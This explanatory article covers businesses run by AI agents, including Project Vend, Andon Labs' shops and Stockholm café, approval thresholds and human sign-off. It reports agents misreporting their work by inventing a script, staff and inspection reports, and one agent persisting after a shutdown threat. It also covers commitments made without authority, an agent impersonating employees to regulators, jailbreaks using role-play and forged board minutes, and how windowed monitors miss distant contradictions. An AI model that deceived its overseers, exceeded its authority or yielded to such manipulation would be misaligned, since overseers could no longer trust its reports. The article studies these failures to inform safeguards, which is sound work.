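# Companies run largely by AI agents: purchasing, pricing, contracts and human sign-off

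## How a company hands buying, pricing and contracts to AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as email, a web browser, a price list or a payment card. Since 2025 a small number of businesses have let agents choose what to stock, write to suppliers, set retail prices and draft or even accept contracts. People do less in these businesses, but they still own the company, hold the bank account and have the power to sign. An agent's principal is the person or company it acts for. Most of the practical questions are about how much the principal has allowed the agent to commit, what the principal owes when the agent commits more than that, and what a person's approval is worth when that person did not write the document and may not have read it.

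### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when ordinary software sends it a goal (such as keeping a shop in stock without losing money), standing instructions, notes from earlier work and a list of tools. The model outputs a request to use one of the tools, such as a search of a wholesaler's catalogue. The software runs the search, adds the result to the text and sends it back to the model, which produces the next request. The loop repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished or refers it to a person. *The autonomous company* (Michalewski, 2026) describes how the software company Replit builds its agents, including a step, absent from simpler set-ups, in which the agent checks its own result before it continues.

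An agent's notes deserve more attention than they usually get, because the agent treats them as facts. Andon Labs, a startup that puts agents in charge of small businesses, assigned its agent Vendo to buy supplies for a Fortune conference, with about 25 of the magazine's journalists sending it requests. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that Vendo lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when it had not bought them, and then ordered everything the night before the event. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents*, reports that made-up information also entered the memory of the agents at HurumoAI, a startup that a journalist staffed with agents, and stayed there as fact.

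An agent's power depends on two settings that are easy to confuse. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's regulator for information technology and media, separates an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions let it do) from its autonomy (how far it chooses its own steps). An agent with a company card and a rigid checklist has a wide action-space and little autonomy. A research agent that plans freely but can only read web pages has high autonomy and a narrow action-space, which doesn't let it spend money. A firm has to get both settings right when it gives an agent delegated authority, meaning the kinds of decision an agent or employee can make, and the sums they can commit, without asking.

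### One order through the firm

Take an invented order: a gift shop is running out of mugs and needs 200 more.

| Step | What an agent can do | Where a person usually still acts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Need | Read sales and stock records and predict when the mugs run out | Sets the budget and the kind of goods the shop sells |
| Supplier search | Check approved suppliers and existing contracts, look for new ones | Admits a new supplier to the list |
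| Quote | Ask for prices, compare them, bargain within limits | Rules on offers outside the limits |
| Contract | Draft terms or fill in a standard form | Approves and signs, above all when the commitment is long or costly |
| Order | Place it by email or through a website | Approves it above a set amount |
| Delivery | Track the parcel and chase the carrier | Opens the box, counts the mugs, fills the shelf |
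| Invoice | Match it against the order and the delivery record | Settles mismatches |
| Payment | Pay within a limit | Controls the account and releases large sums |
| Resale price | Set the shelf price and change it | Sets a minimum margin, if anyone does |

The column on agents is closer to what firms can build than to what most of them have. It draws on lists by two consultancies that sell advice on the subject, PwC and Deloitte. PwC's *How AI agents are transforming procurement* covers the early steps and leaves people to approve the agents' output and make any high-risk or high-value decision. Deloitte's list extends to negotiation, payment and invoice matching, with agents passing exceptions to a person. *From Automation to Autonomy*, by the market-research firm IBISWorld, gives a more modest list of present uses, none of which commits money: agents check purchase requests against company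 policy, collect information on suppliers, route approvals to the right person and flag contracts close to renewal.

The steps also differ in how easily the firm can undo them. If the agent prices the mugs too low, the shop loses some margin until somebody notices and changes the price. It is much harder to reverse a payment or a promise to buy 200 mugs every month for two years. Delivery has a different weakness, because the agent learns that 200 mugs arrived only if someone counts them and types in the number. Its later decisions on the invoice and the payment therefore depend on that person's count being right.

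Headlines about businesses "run by AI" often don't distinguish between who makes the decisions, who does the physical work and who is legally responsible. Lichtenberg reports that at Andon Market, Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, the agent Luna chose two full-time workers, who run the shop floor and are legally employed by Andon Labs. Co-founder Lukas Petersson's claim of having no human decision-makers therefore covers only decisions, not physical work or legal responsibility.

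An AI agent cannot be held legally responsible because it is not a legal person and has no assets of its own, but the founder is not necessarily liable for everything it does. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) imagines a founder who gives a team of agents their first instructions and then leaves them without oversight. If those agents do something that would be a civil or criminal wrong if a human did it, a court would have to decide whether the founder is liable as an employer is for its staff, which the paper treats as a difficult question. IMDA's position is simpler, holding that organisations remain accountable for the agents they deploy, but its framework is guidance and does not settle how a court would rule.

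### Drafting a contract and accepting one

A company can discard a contract that an agent has drafted, but an agent that accepts a contract may change what the company owes. Aaron Sneed, who runs a defence-technology company in Florida with 15 agents, uses his legal agent to prepare documents. He holds that only a human lawyer can make the important decisions based on them, according to ABP Live, an Indian news site that covered the company in 2026.

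This line is hard to maintain because accepting a contract rarely looks like signing one. Replying "agreed, please ship" to a supplier's quote may be enough, and so may clicking a button that places an order on the seller's terms. A firm that gives its agent an outgoing mailbox or a payment card has therefore probably given it the means to make contracts, even if its staff think of it as a drafting assistant. Without having decided to, the firm can end up doing what lawyers call automated contracting, in which software forms or performs a contract and no person reviews each step.

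### Forms of human sign-off

Human sign-off is a person's approval that an agent must obtain before its proposal takes effect. In the strictest version, a person approves every action, which takes time. Viktor Farcic, a software engineer who works alone with agents, allows about an hour to check and correct each new piece of software and gets through roughly five a night. In DevOps Paradox's *Zero-Human Companies Still Need Humans* (2026), he calculates that a hundred a day would take nineteen more people. An order for mugs needs less than an hour, but past some volume reviewers still limit how fast the firm can act. IMDA concedes that continuous human oversight of all agent work becomes impractical at scale.

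Most firms that want more speed will probably set an approval threshold, an amount or level of risk above which the agent must ask a person. Buyers disagree about where to set it. In a survey reported in Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Supply Chain Leaders Struggle to Keep up With AI Spend Control*, 20% would let an agent complete purchases under $10,000 with suitable controls, 14% would stop at $1,000, and 15% would never allow it. These answers show what buyers say they would accept, which is weaker evidence than a record of what they do. A threshold on single orders also doesn't limit total spending. Eleven orders of $950 each pass under a $1,000 limit and commit the firm to $10,450. A cap on total spending prevents this, and some firms use one. Light Anchor, a two-person startup that runs online shops with agents, says in Y Combinator's *Light Anchor* that it gives its "CEO agent"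 a budget of $10,000 per brand.

When a person approves only exceptions, they see whatever looks unusual, even if the amount is small. IMDA gives the example of a delivery route twice as long as the median. Somebody must define "unusual" in advance. A fixed rule in the software works whatever the agent concludes, but if the agent decides when to ask, the check depends on the same judgement the firm wanted to check. IMDA therefore prefers fixed rules to written instructions for higher-risk actions. It also advises firms to block an action by default when the human supervisor can't be reached, which matters for agents that work through the night.

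Two looser arrangements are often treated as sign-off, although the agent doesn't wait for a person's approval in either. In the first, someone reads the agent's logs afterwards and corrects what went wrong. This may be adequate for shelf prices, but with payments the firm mostly learns what it has already lost. In the second, a person can stop the agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) ranks agents by the role left to the user, who at the highest level is an "observer" with activity logs and an emergency off switch. The paper leaves open what should happen after someone uses the switch. A trading business that stops an agent may still have goods in transit and suppliers to pay.

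### What a signature does

A signature, or the click on "approve" that increasingly replaces it, binds the firm, so the supplier can rely on the deal. The signer is also stating that somebody checked the document, and is the person who will have to answer if the deal turns out badly.

In a small firm without agents, there is little reason to distinguish signing a contract from checking it, because the owner who negotiated the price also reads the contract and signs it. Once an agent does the negotiating and drafting, the owner's click still binds the firm and carries the owner's name, but the owner may no longer check the contract. An owner who doesn't is a nominal signatory, someone whose name is on a document or approval but who neither wrote nor examined it. The supplier cannot tell whether the owner checked, and may not care as long as it gets paid.

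IMDA suggests that firms track how often reviewers reject or change an agent's proposals, and how long they take, because a very low rate or very quick answers may mean that reviewers are approving proposals without checking them properly. They may also mean that the agent is good at the job, so the firm would still need to investigate. A firm can also deliberately give the jobs of reviewing drafts and overseeing the process to different people. IMDA describes how PwC Singapore uses agents to draft sections of internal reports. Subject specialists review and approve each draft, while a separate "use case owner" remains accountable for responsible use of the system and for making sure that the human review happens. Because the reports are internal, nobody has to bind the firm to an outsider. A purchasing department would also need to decide who can do that.

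### How common such firms are

Official statistics don't show how many firms let AI commit money, only how many use it. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of U.S. businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. TechInformed, citing a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, puts the figure for the second quarter of 2026 at just over 21%. Firms that hand purchasing to an agent must be a small part of this group. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 57% of firms using AI did so in three business functions or fewer, most often sales and marketing, and that sourcing, production and distribution were the functions least likely to use it.

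Only about 10% of the businesses in the Census survey responded, though that still gave some 117,000 answers. The survey covers only businesses with employees, so it misses founders who work alone with AI agents.

Vendors report far higher numbers. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) describes a survey by CrewAI, which sells agent software, in which 65% of respondents said their enterprises already use agents. Part of the gap exists because large companies use more AI. The Census working paper puts use at 50% to 60% among very large firms in information, finance and professional services. But companies that "use agents" may delegate very little to them. When the consultancy BCG surveyed more than 200 technology and purchasing leaders in 2026, a clear majority kept a human in control of the agents that help buy technology. 71% named trust in autonomous decisions as an obstacle, and 53% named accountability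 for what agents do.

One-founder companies are multiplying. Thousands of solo operators on the payments platform Stripe have more than $1 million in revenue, according to the Israeli business daily Globes. Their number more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, though Stripe does not attribute all of the growth to AI, according to International Business Times' *The Next Million-Dollar Company Could Have Just One Employee* (2026). The same article describes Claire Vo, whose software company ChatPRD has more than 100,000 users, nine agents and no other full-time employee. Such firms mostly sell software. *Solo founders are using AI to do the work of entire teams* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the model is harder to run in businesses with physical supply chains or heavy regulation, where purchasing and contracts matter most.

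"Zero-human" companies are mainly a sales pitch. Farcic objects that a company with a founder is a one-human company, and the products somewhat support this. Paperclip, an open-source program for running a company of agents, includes budgets and approval gates, and *Paperclip AI Review 2026* (Ganglani, 2026) concludes that the company still needs a human. Polsia, which sells agent-run companies to customers, advertises revenue at a rate of $10 million a year. Its founder, Ben Cera, conceded in The Next New Thing's *This guy says his agent-run company has a $10MM run rate* that about half of customers leave in the first month and that some of the revenue, such as sales of domain names, does not recur. Even if accurate, the $10 million figure measures demand for the tool, not whether the customers' agent-run companies make money.

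*The Agentic Economy* (2026) lists the evidence still needed to show that whole firms or countries have made the change, including firm-level data on which decisions are delegated to agents and how far people can override them. For now, the most detailed accounts of agents trading with real money come from small experiments, most of them by Andon Labs, beginning with a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office.

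## Project Vend: an office shop run by Claude

Project Vend was a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, let Claude run a small shop for its employees. Andon Labs set the shop up and did the physical work. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (June 2025) describes the first month or so. Its sequel, *Project Vend: Phase two* (December 2025), describes what happened after the agent got newer models, better tools and an AI boss.

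### Phase one

The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, which Anthropic nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. According to its instructions, it owned a vending machine, its task was to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Andon Labs would restock and inspect the machine for an hourly fee.

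Claudius could search the web, keep notes, change the prices on the iPad and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging app. Its email tool couldn't send real email. Andon Labs received the messages and played the wholesaler, but Claudius's instructions didn't disclose this. Phase one is therefore evidence about choosing stock, setting prices and handling customers, but not really about dealing with suppliers.

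The agent, Claudius, was good at finding suppliers. When an employee asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch products. It also refused orders for sensitive items. But it was bad at making money. Someone offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. For a time it told customers to send payments to a Venmo account that did not exist.

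The largest loss came from tungsten cubes. An employee asked for one as a joke, other people joined in, and Claudius began taking orders for what it called "specialty metal items". It quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, then bought many of them for more than it was charging. According to AI Central's *AI Runs the Store*, the shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800 over the month.

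Employees talked Claudius into issuing discount codes, and others then used the codes to get their earlier quotes lowered. When an employee asked why the shop gave Anthropic staff 25% off when they were 99% of its customers, Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to drop the codes, but within days it was offering them again. Anthropic suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant customers' requests. This explains the discounts well, but not the missed Irn-Bru sale, where agreeing to the customer's request would also have made the shop $85.

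The oddest episode ran from 31 March to 1 April 2025. Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with Sarah, a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service. It then claimed to have signed its contract with Andon Labs in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. The claims stopped after Claudius wrote notes about an imaginary meeting in which security told it that the whole thing was an April Fool's joke.

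Anthropic does not know what triggered this. The invented signing and meeting would matter more to a firm than the better-remembered blazer, because the firm may have to prove what it agreed and with whom.

### Phase two: cost records and required checks

For phase two, Anthropic moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later to Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item in stock. It got a customer relationship management system (software that records customers, suppliers, orders and deliveries) and a browser for comparing suppliers' prices. It could also create payment links, so that customers paid before it ordered anything. Anthropic withheld a payment interface so that Claudius would always have to go to a person before buying. A human therefore made each purchase.

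In phase one, Claudius tended to answer requests for new products immediately, with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Anthropic then instructed it to check both with its research tools before replying. Prices went up and waits got longer, but the quotes were more realistic. Anthropic counts this among its most effective changes and describes it as rediscovering that bureaucracy matters.

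The business recovered and expanded to New York and London. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, based on Anthropic's charts, reports heavy losses in April and May 2025 and a profit every week from October. Some of the profit came from merchandise, which a separate agent called Clothius designed and ordered. Branded stress balls earned a margin of more than 40%, while branded hats sold at a loss of 50%. Some of the tungsten cubes also became profitable after Andon Labs bought a laser machine to engrave them in-house.

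It is hard to tell how much each change contributed, because Anthropic replaced the model, the tools and the instructions over the same months, and it notes that customers were also getting tired of haggling. Its ranking of the changes is therefore a judgement. That judgement is believable for the required checks, because they directly addressed the problem with the cubes, where Claudius had quoted a price without knowing the cost.

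### The AI supervisor

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash that acted as CEO. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report back to it in a Slack channel for agents. In one message, Cash said that every financial decision needed the CEO's approval and that every price had to leave a margin of at least 50%. In the same message, Cash misstated how far the shop was from its $15,000 revenue target by about $64.

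After Cash arrived as supervisor, discounts fell by about 80% and free items halved. But when Claudius asked for permission to treat a customer leniently, Cash agreed about eight times as often as it refused. It refused more than a hundred requests, so it must have granted roughly eight hundred or more. Refunds also tripled and store credits doubled. A refund costs the shop the whole price of an item, while a discount costs only part of it, so the shop had probably replaced some discounts with a more expensive kind of leniency. The better instructions and the wearier customers may also explain part of the fall in discounts. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have started to make money despite Cash, its CEO.

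Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025), released in August, describes a deployment in which two agents handled daily operations under a third that acted as CEO. Over several months, Andon Labs saw no case of an operations agent overruling or sidestepping the CEO. The problem was the CEO's decisions. Cash, the CEO agent, ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, and Anthropic observes that they shared many of the same blind spots. A human manager is a useful check partly because they know things the employee doesn't, or don't mind disappointing the customer. Cash had the same training to be helpful as Claudius, and seems to have had little information beyond what Claudius reported. Claudius could get information from outside the model by looking up a wholesale price, whereas asking Cash only gave it a second answer from Claude.

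Two copies of one model can also make each other's behavior worse. Anthropic's staff sometimes arrived to find that the two agents had been messaging all night about "eternal transcendence", and Andon Labs found that agents' language tended to become more grandiose the longer they talked to each other. More forceful instructions eventually dealt with these conversations. A supervisor built on a different model might have been stricter, but Anthropic does not report testing one.

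The required checks were also weak because they were only instructions, which Claudius could in principle have skipped. No chat message, however, could get it to spend money through a payment interface it didn't have.

### The onion contract

During phase two, a product engineer at Anthropic asked Claudius whether it would lock in a price for a large amount of onions to be bought in January. Neither Claudius nor Cash objected. Cash called the price lock brilliant and wrote out terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260 in total. The price was the midpoint of one supplier's range of $0.50 to $0.80, and a second supplier had not yet quoted.

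Under these terms, the engineer would buy the onions directly in January, not through the shop, and the two sides would then settle the difference between the market price and $0.65. If onions cost $0.80, the shop would owe the engineer 400 × $0.15 = $60. If they cost $0.50, the engineer would owe the shop $60. The shop could gain at most $260, if onions became free, but its possible loss had no upper limit. It charged nothing for taking this risk, so the contract was a poor one for a snack shop regardless of whether it was legal.

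Another employee then told the agents about the Onion Futures Act, a US law of 1958, and Cash cancelled the plan. Anthropic treats the contract as the kind the Act bans, but that is uncertain. The Act's text in the U.S. Code (2024) prohibits contracts for onions for future delivery "on or subject to the rules of any board of trade", with a fine of up to $5,000. GovInfo's *Title 7—Agriculture* defines a board of trade as any organised exchange or other trading facility, and an office Slack channel is probably neither. An ordinary advance order of onions would be safer because, as PolicyRisk's *Title 7—Agriculture* summarises the definitions, "future delivery" excludes a sale of real goods that the seller ships later. Cash's version would not qualify for that exception, since the shop would ship nothing, and other rules on financial derivatives might apply to it, so a careful lawyer would still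 have advised against the deal.

Neither agent raised any of this because nothing prompted them to check the law. The required checks covered only prices and delivery times, and the only reviewer was another copy of Claude that was just as inclined to please the engineer. The Act is a well-known curiosity, so it was quite possibly in Claude's training data, and Cash dropped the plan as soon as someone mentioned the Act.

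The rule that a human made every purchase would not have helped either. The engineer was going to buy the onions, so no purchase request would have reached the person with the payment card. The shop would have taken on the obligation by sending a Slack message. The shop avoided this obligation because a colleague who knew an obscure law happened to be reading the channel.

Claudius made other commitments in the same way. After someone reported shoplifting, it tried to hire that person as a security officer at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, and withdrew the offer only after a colleague pointed out that it had no authority to employ anyone. During a vote on the CEO agent's name, Claudius announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected as the actual CEO, and the people running the experiment had to step in to give the post to Cash.

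### Fifty thousand dollars of credit

By then, Andon Labs was running shops besides Anthropic's. Its safety report covers seven machines in the offices of AI companies and firms close to them, using six different models. The machines had more than 500 customers and total sales of just over $14,000. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit by August 2025, even though staff regularly intervened. Customers at each site tried to trick the agents several times a day, far more dishonesty than an ordinary shop would face.

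An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 made the most expensive promise. It had announced a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost $1, and it agreed that this included a Tesla Cybertruck. When one customer asked to buy credit for later, the agent offered $50 of credit for $1. A second customer, whom Andon Labs calls Ben, asked for a thousand of these. The agent first treated this as a request for $1,000 of credit for $1,000. Ben told it to do the arithmetic properly, and it agreed to sell him $50,000 of credit for $1,000. It then let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit. After a further $13 of orders, Ben had a balance of $48,987 and had apparently paid nothing.

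This was a loss on paper, though Andon Labs describes it as a direct loss of $49,000. When someone asked whether the Happy Hour was financially viable, the agent sent Andon Labs an alarmed request for guidance, estimating the cost of the promised goods at about $493,345 against $40 of revenue. It also counted Ben's $1,000 as a major injection of cash. It eventually cancelled the Happy Hour orders, which a shop with outside customers might not have been able to do so easily.

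The agents did much less damage when a person had to approve or complete their actions. One customer pretended to have a $1 million budget for new language-processing algorithms, and the agent drafted an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that presented the vending business as a "B2B services company" ready to move quickly on a licence. A human reviewer rejected the email before it was sent. The agents could also see only the display names of Slack users, so customers created a profile identical to that of an Andon Labs employee and got an agent to agree to resell Apple MacBooks for $5 each. The laptops were never ordered, because a person had to place the final order and did not do so.

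Andon Labs had people check outgoing emails and payments before they went out, and those checks worked. But nobody checked the agents' messages to customers, even though an agent sold Ben his credit just by sending a message.

Agents that depend on people can stall when those people are away. Andon Labs handled refunds by hand, and once nobody answered for more than half an hour while customers were asking for their money. The CEO agent wrote page after page about a "nuclear" payment crisis and filled its task list with meaningless entries. It took no harmful action but did little useful work while it waited.

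### Invented tools and invented colleagues

Some of the agents' false statements described in the safety report were about how the business checks its own work, so they could have misled the people responsible for approvals. Axel Backlund, Andon Labs' other co-founder, asked an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 how it was using Amazon. The agent described a script that logged in to the company's account, filled the cart and stopped at the last page, leaving a human to click the order button, but no such script existed. When Backlund challenged it, the agent gave him the script's name and a list of its inputs. It never admitted making the script up, even after he threatened to replace the model or shut the system down, and only offered to stop preparing carts this way.

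The agent was describing a form of human sign-off. Anyone who believed the agent would have clicked the button thinking that software had already selected the right product, quantity and address.

In another shop, Petersson asked who made sure prices were fair to everyone. The agent, which ran on gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, answered that a pricing and finance team of four reviewed them, with at least two members checking every change. He asked for their names. The model wrote in its reasoning that it had no names and should not make any up, but then it listed four. When asked for the latest monthly safety inspection, it produced a link to a document that did not exist and a summary reporting no fire hazards. Andon Labs finds that in nearly all of its agents' apparent deceptions, the agent makes something up to satisfy the person asking. That is perhaps less sinister than hiding theft,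 but a landlord or insurer who relied on the inspection report would be just as misled.

### How the monitors read the messages

Andon Labs' staff could read most of the Slack conversations themselves, but not all the reasoning, tool use and messages between agents. For these they used monitors, which are separate AI systems that read an agent's messages and actions and report suspected misconduct. Each monitor read only a short window of messages at a time to save money, and each window overlapped with the next.

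If each window held 20 messages and shared five with the next (the numbers are invented), any five consecutive messages would appear together in at least one window. This would keep a customer's trick and the agent's reply within such an exchange from being split between windows where each looks innocent. Overlap doesn't help with messages that are far apart. If an agent promises a refund in message 10 and denies having promised it in message 300, no window contains both.

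The monitors were told to look for clear misconduct or obviously harmful content, which they could often spot from a short window of messages. A Cybertruck for $1 looks wrong without any other context. The Amazon script looked fine because the agent's answers were detailed and consistent, and showing that they were false required knowing which tools the agent really had. Backlund knew this, but a monitor reading twenty messages probably would not. Andon Labs acknowledges the limitation and says its monitors often could not verify whether an agent was telling the truth.

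To address this, Andon Labs staff periodically exported an agent's whole history in much larger overlapping pieces, each as long as a reasoning model could take in, and had the model search them for misconduct. This second reading catches more of the contradictions between distant messages, but it happens too late to stop a sale. It also can't settle questions whose answers aren't in the text, such as whether a parcel arrived. Andon Labs gives no figures for how much either reading caught.

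### The newsroom test

In November 2025 Anthropic let outsiders try to break the system. The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), by the columnist Joanna Stern, describes three weeks in which Claudius sold snacks to the paper's journalists. The first version ran on Sonnet 3.7, and a human, usually Stern, had to approve each purchase. With only a few people in the Slack channel, Claudius kept to its rules and refused to order a PlayStation 5. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. One of them, Katherine Long, persuaded it over more than 140 messages that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it then announced two hours of free goods. A colleague made up a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat and told Claudius it was breaking it. He also demanded that it stop charging, and all prices went to zero.

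Claudius also bought a PlayStation 5 after all, along with a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them away. By then the business was more than $1,000 in the red. Human approval was compulsory at the time, so a person presumably approved the PlayStation. Approval is a weak safeguard if the approver doesn't mind losses or even enjoys them, as may have been the case with Stern, who didn't own the shop and had an article to write.

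The second version used Sonnet 4.5 and had Seymour Cash as CEO. Unlike the shop in Anthropic's own office, it could place orders of up to $80 without asking. A dozen orders at that limit would have used up nearly all of the $1,000 starting balance. For a while the agents refused price cuts and special requests. Long then produced a forged document stating that the business was a public-benefit corporation whose purpose included fun, and forged minutes in which its board suspended Cash's approval powers and all for-profit sales.

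Claudius reported the minutes to Cash as an apparent fabrication and an attempted fraud. Cash rightly replied that Long must get one of four named people to confirm the meeting, and that nobody should act on the minutes until then. But after more discussion between the two agents, Cash accepted the board's decision and everything was free again. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agents might have lost track of their goals as their context filled up with conversation. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the test, added that this model had fewer guardrails than the one ordinary users get. In either case, the defence depended on the agents reaching the same conclusion every time someone reopened the question. If software had accepted changes to the CEO's powers only from a particular account, Long would have had to break into that account, which is much harder than making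 a PDF.

These results all date from 2025, and later models do better. Petersson told Lichtenberg in June 2026 that after six months the machine in Anthropic's office was running so well that it had become a bit boring. Andon Labs has since moved on to a whole shop, which Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes. When an editor at Fortune sent the newer agent Vendo a forged letter on hotel letterhead that named senior staff, Vendo rejected the request. Claudius and Cash had also rejected Long's minutes at first, so it would be useful to test whether Vendo still refuses after a hundred more messages.

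## Andon Market and Andon Café: a leased shop and a café managed by agents

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm and put an AI agent in charge of each. According to its launch announcement, quoted in Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*, the company had decided that running vending machines was now too easy for the best models. The new businesses had leases and employees, and most of their customers didn't work for AI companies. The agents also dealt with real suppliers from the start, which Claudius could not do in the first phase of Project Vend.

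### Luna's shop

Andon Market sells books, candles, prints, games and branded goods on Union Street, in the expensive Cow Hollow district. Andon Labs leased the shop for three years at $7,500 a month, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). Andon Labs gave the agent, Luna, a budget of $100,000, internet access and a company card, and told it to open a store and make a profit. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026). Luna watches the shop through security cameras. Customers pick up a corded phone to tell it what they are buying, and the total appears on an iPad.

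The founders told Good Morning America that Andon Labs' own employees did the physical work at first, until Luna concluded that it needed someone to open the shop every day. Luna advertised on the job site Indeed and held about 20 interviews with its camera off, most lasting five to 15 minutes. It turned down computer science and physics students because they had no retail experience. It sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked, and explained that this was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing" because it might put off good candidates.

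Luna was less reliable once the shop was open. The day after opening, it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in. In June, John Torous and Jill Noorily, who work on digital psychiatry at the hospital Beth Israel Deaconess, tried to buy two mugs. Luna was offline, and nobody had authorised the employee on duty to take payment. The Next Web reports that the purchase then took about two weeks of emails and failed payment links, and that the mugs arrived broken. The sale failed in the shop because the firm had delegated too little authority to the employee, whereas the usual worry is that a firm will delegate too much to an agent.

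### Mona's café

The café's agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini. Hanna Petersson, a member of Andon Labs' technical staff, told the Associated Press that Mona's instructions were to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the details by itself (AP report summarised in Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). Mona had a budget of $21,000. It arranged electricity and internet, got a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with bread and pastry wholesalers. Mona also designed the menu and recruited the baristas through online advertisements and phone interviews, according to *Stockholms-fiket som drivs av AI-Mona* on the Swedish business site Dagens PS.

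Mona's ordering was poor. In the first week it bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so it ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. Both stories come from Andon Labs' account, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). Mona also bought 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. It sometimes ordered too much bread, and sometimes ordered it so late that the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

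Hanna Petersson blames the model's limited context window, which is the amount of text it can take in at once. When an old order drops out of the window, Mona can no longer take it into account. This would explain repeat orders, but not the eggs, which were a mistake because the kitchen had no stove. Keeping a stock record in the window at all times would probably prevent many of the repeat orders.

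The barista Kajetan Grzelczak displays the useless purchases on a "wall of shame", but he told Dagens PS that Mona was a surprisingly good boss. He said it communicates well and lets him add his own items to the menu.

More worryingly, Mona impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators in its first weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. A nominal signatory usually at least clicks "approve", but these employees' names were on messages they hadn't written, and an official with questions about the emails would have gone to them. Human sign-off doesn't help if the agent can supply the human's name. The firm would need to check outgoing messages or use a form of approval that the agent can't imitate by typing.

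### What people kept

| Area | What the agents do | What Andon Labs does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Premises | Choose the design and the opening hours | Signed both leases |
| Goods | Find suppliers, choose stock, place orders | Approves significant purchases at the San Francisco shop |
| Prices | Set them | Can intervene |
| Staff | Advertise, interview, make offers, plan shifts, grant leave | Formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay |
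| Dismissal | Recommend it | Reviews the recommendation and carries it out |
| Supervision | Refer problems they can't solve to people | Receives alerts and steps in through Slack |

Co-founder Lukas Petersson told USA TODAY that Andon Labs had to sign the San Francisco lease but that Luna otherwise had full autonomy. "Full" is an exaggeration, because Moneywise's *‘It feels dystopian’* reports that the company's operations team still approves significant purchases. The article doesn't give a threshold for significant purchases. People also made the shop's largest known commitment, the lease, before Luna had any say. The rent comes to $270,000 over three years, almost three times Luna's budget.

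The alert system continuously compares Luna's actions with its standing instructions and notifies Andon Labs when Luna breaks a rule. It should catch actions the instructions forbid, but it is less likely to catch a foolish decision that breaks no rule, such as Luna's order of 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom, most of which it then put on sale in the shop.

Andon Market's website calls the shop San Francisco's first "AI-owned" boutique and gives Luna the title of owner. But according to News Anyway, the shop is a subsidiary of Vendings and Stuff, which Andon Labs fully owns. A supplier who read only the website could be confused about who owed it money.

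### Which contracts the agents made

The most direct account of Luna's contracts is *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name on Andon Market's website. It states that Luna makes most daily decisions on suppliers, prices and orders without human input, and takes problems such as broken tools or uncertainty about strategy to "the Board", Luna's name for the people at Andon Labs. In the week of the post, Luna had approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, as well as consignment deals for art. In a consignment deal, the shop displays goods that still belong to the artist and pays for them if they sell. Such a deal lasts longer than a simple order because the shop has to look after the artist's property and keep track of what it owes.

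Leah Stamm, Luna's main human contact at Andon Labs, confirmed some of the service contracts. She told the local television station KRON4 that Luna had registered the business for rubbish and recycling collection and arranged the installation of an ADT security system. The AP reported similar arrangements for the café, covering electricity, internet and wholesale accounts.

These accounts show that the agents chose the supplier and made the arrangements, but not which company each contract names as the customer or whether anyone at Andon Labs clicked a final button. The customer can't have been Luna or Mona, since neither is a legal person.

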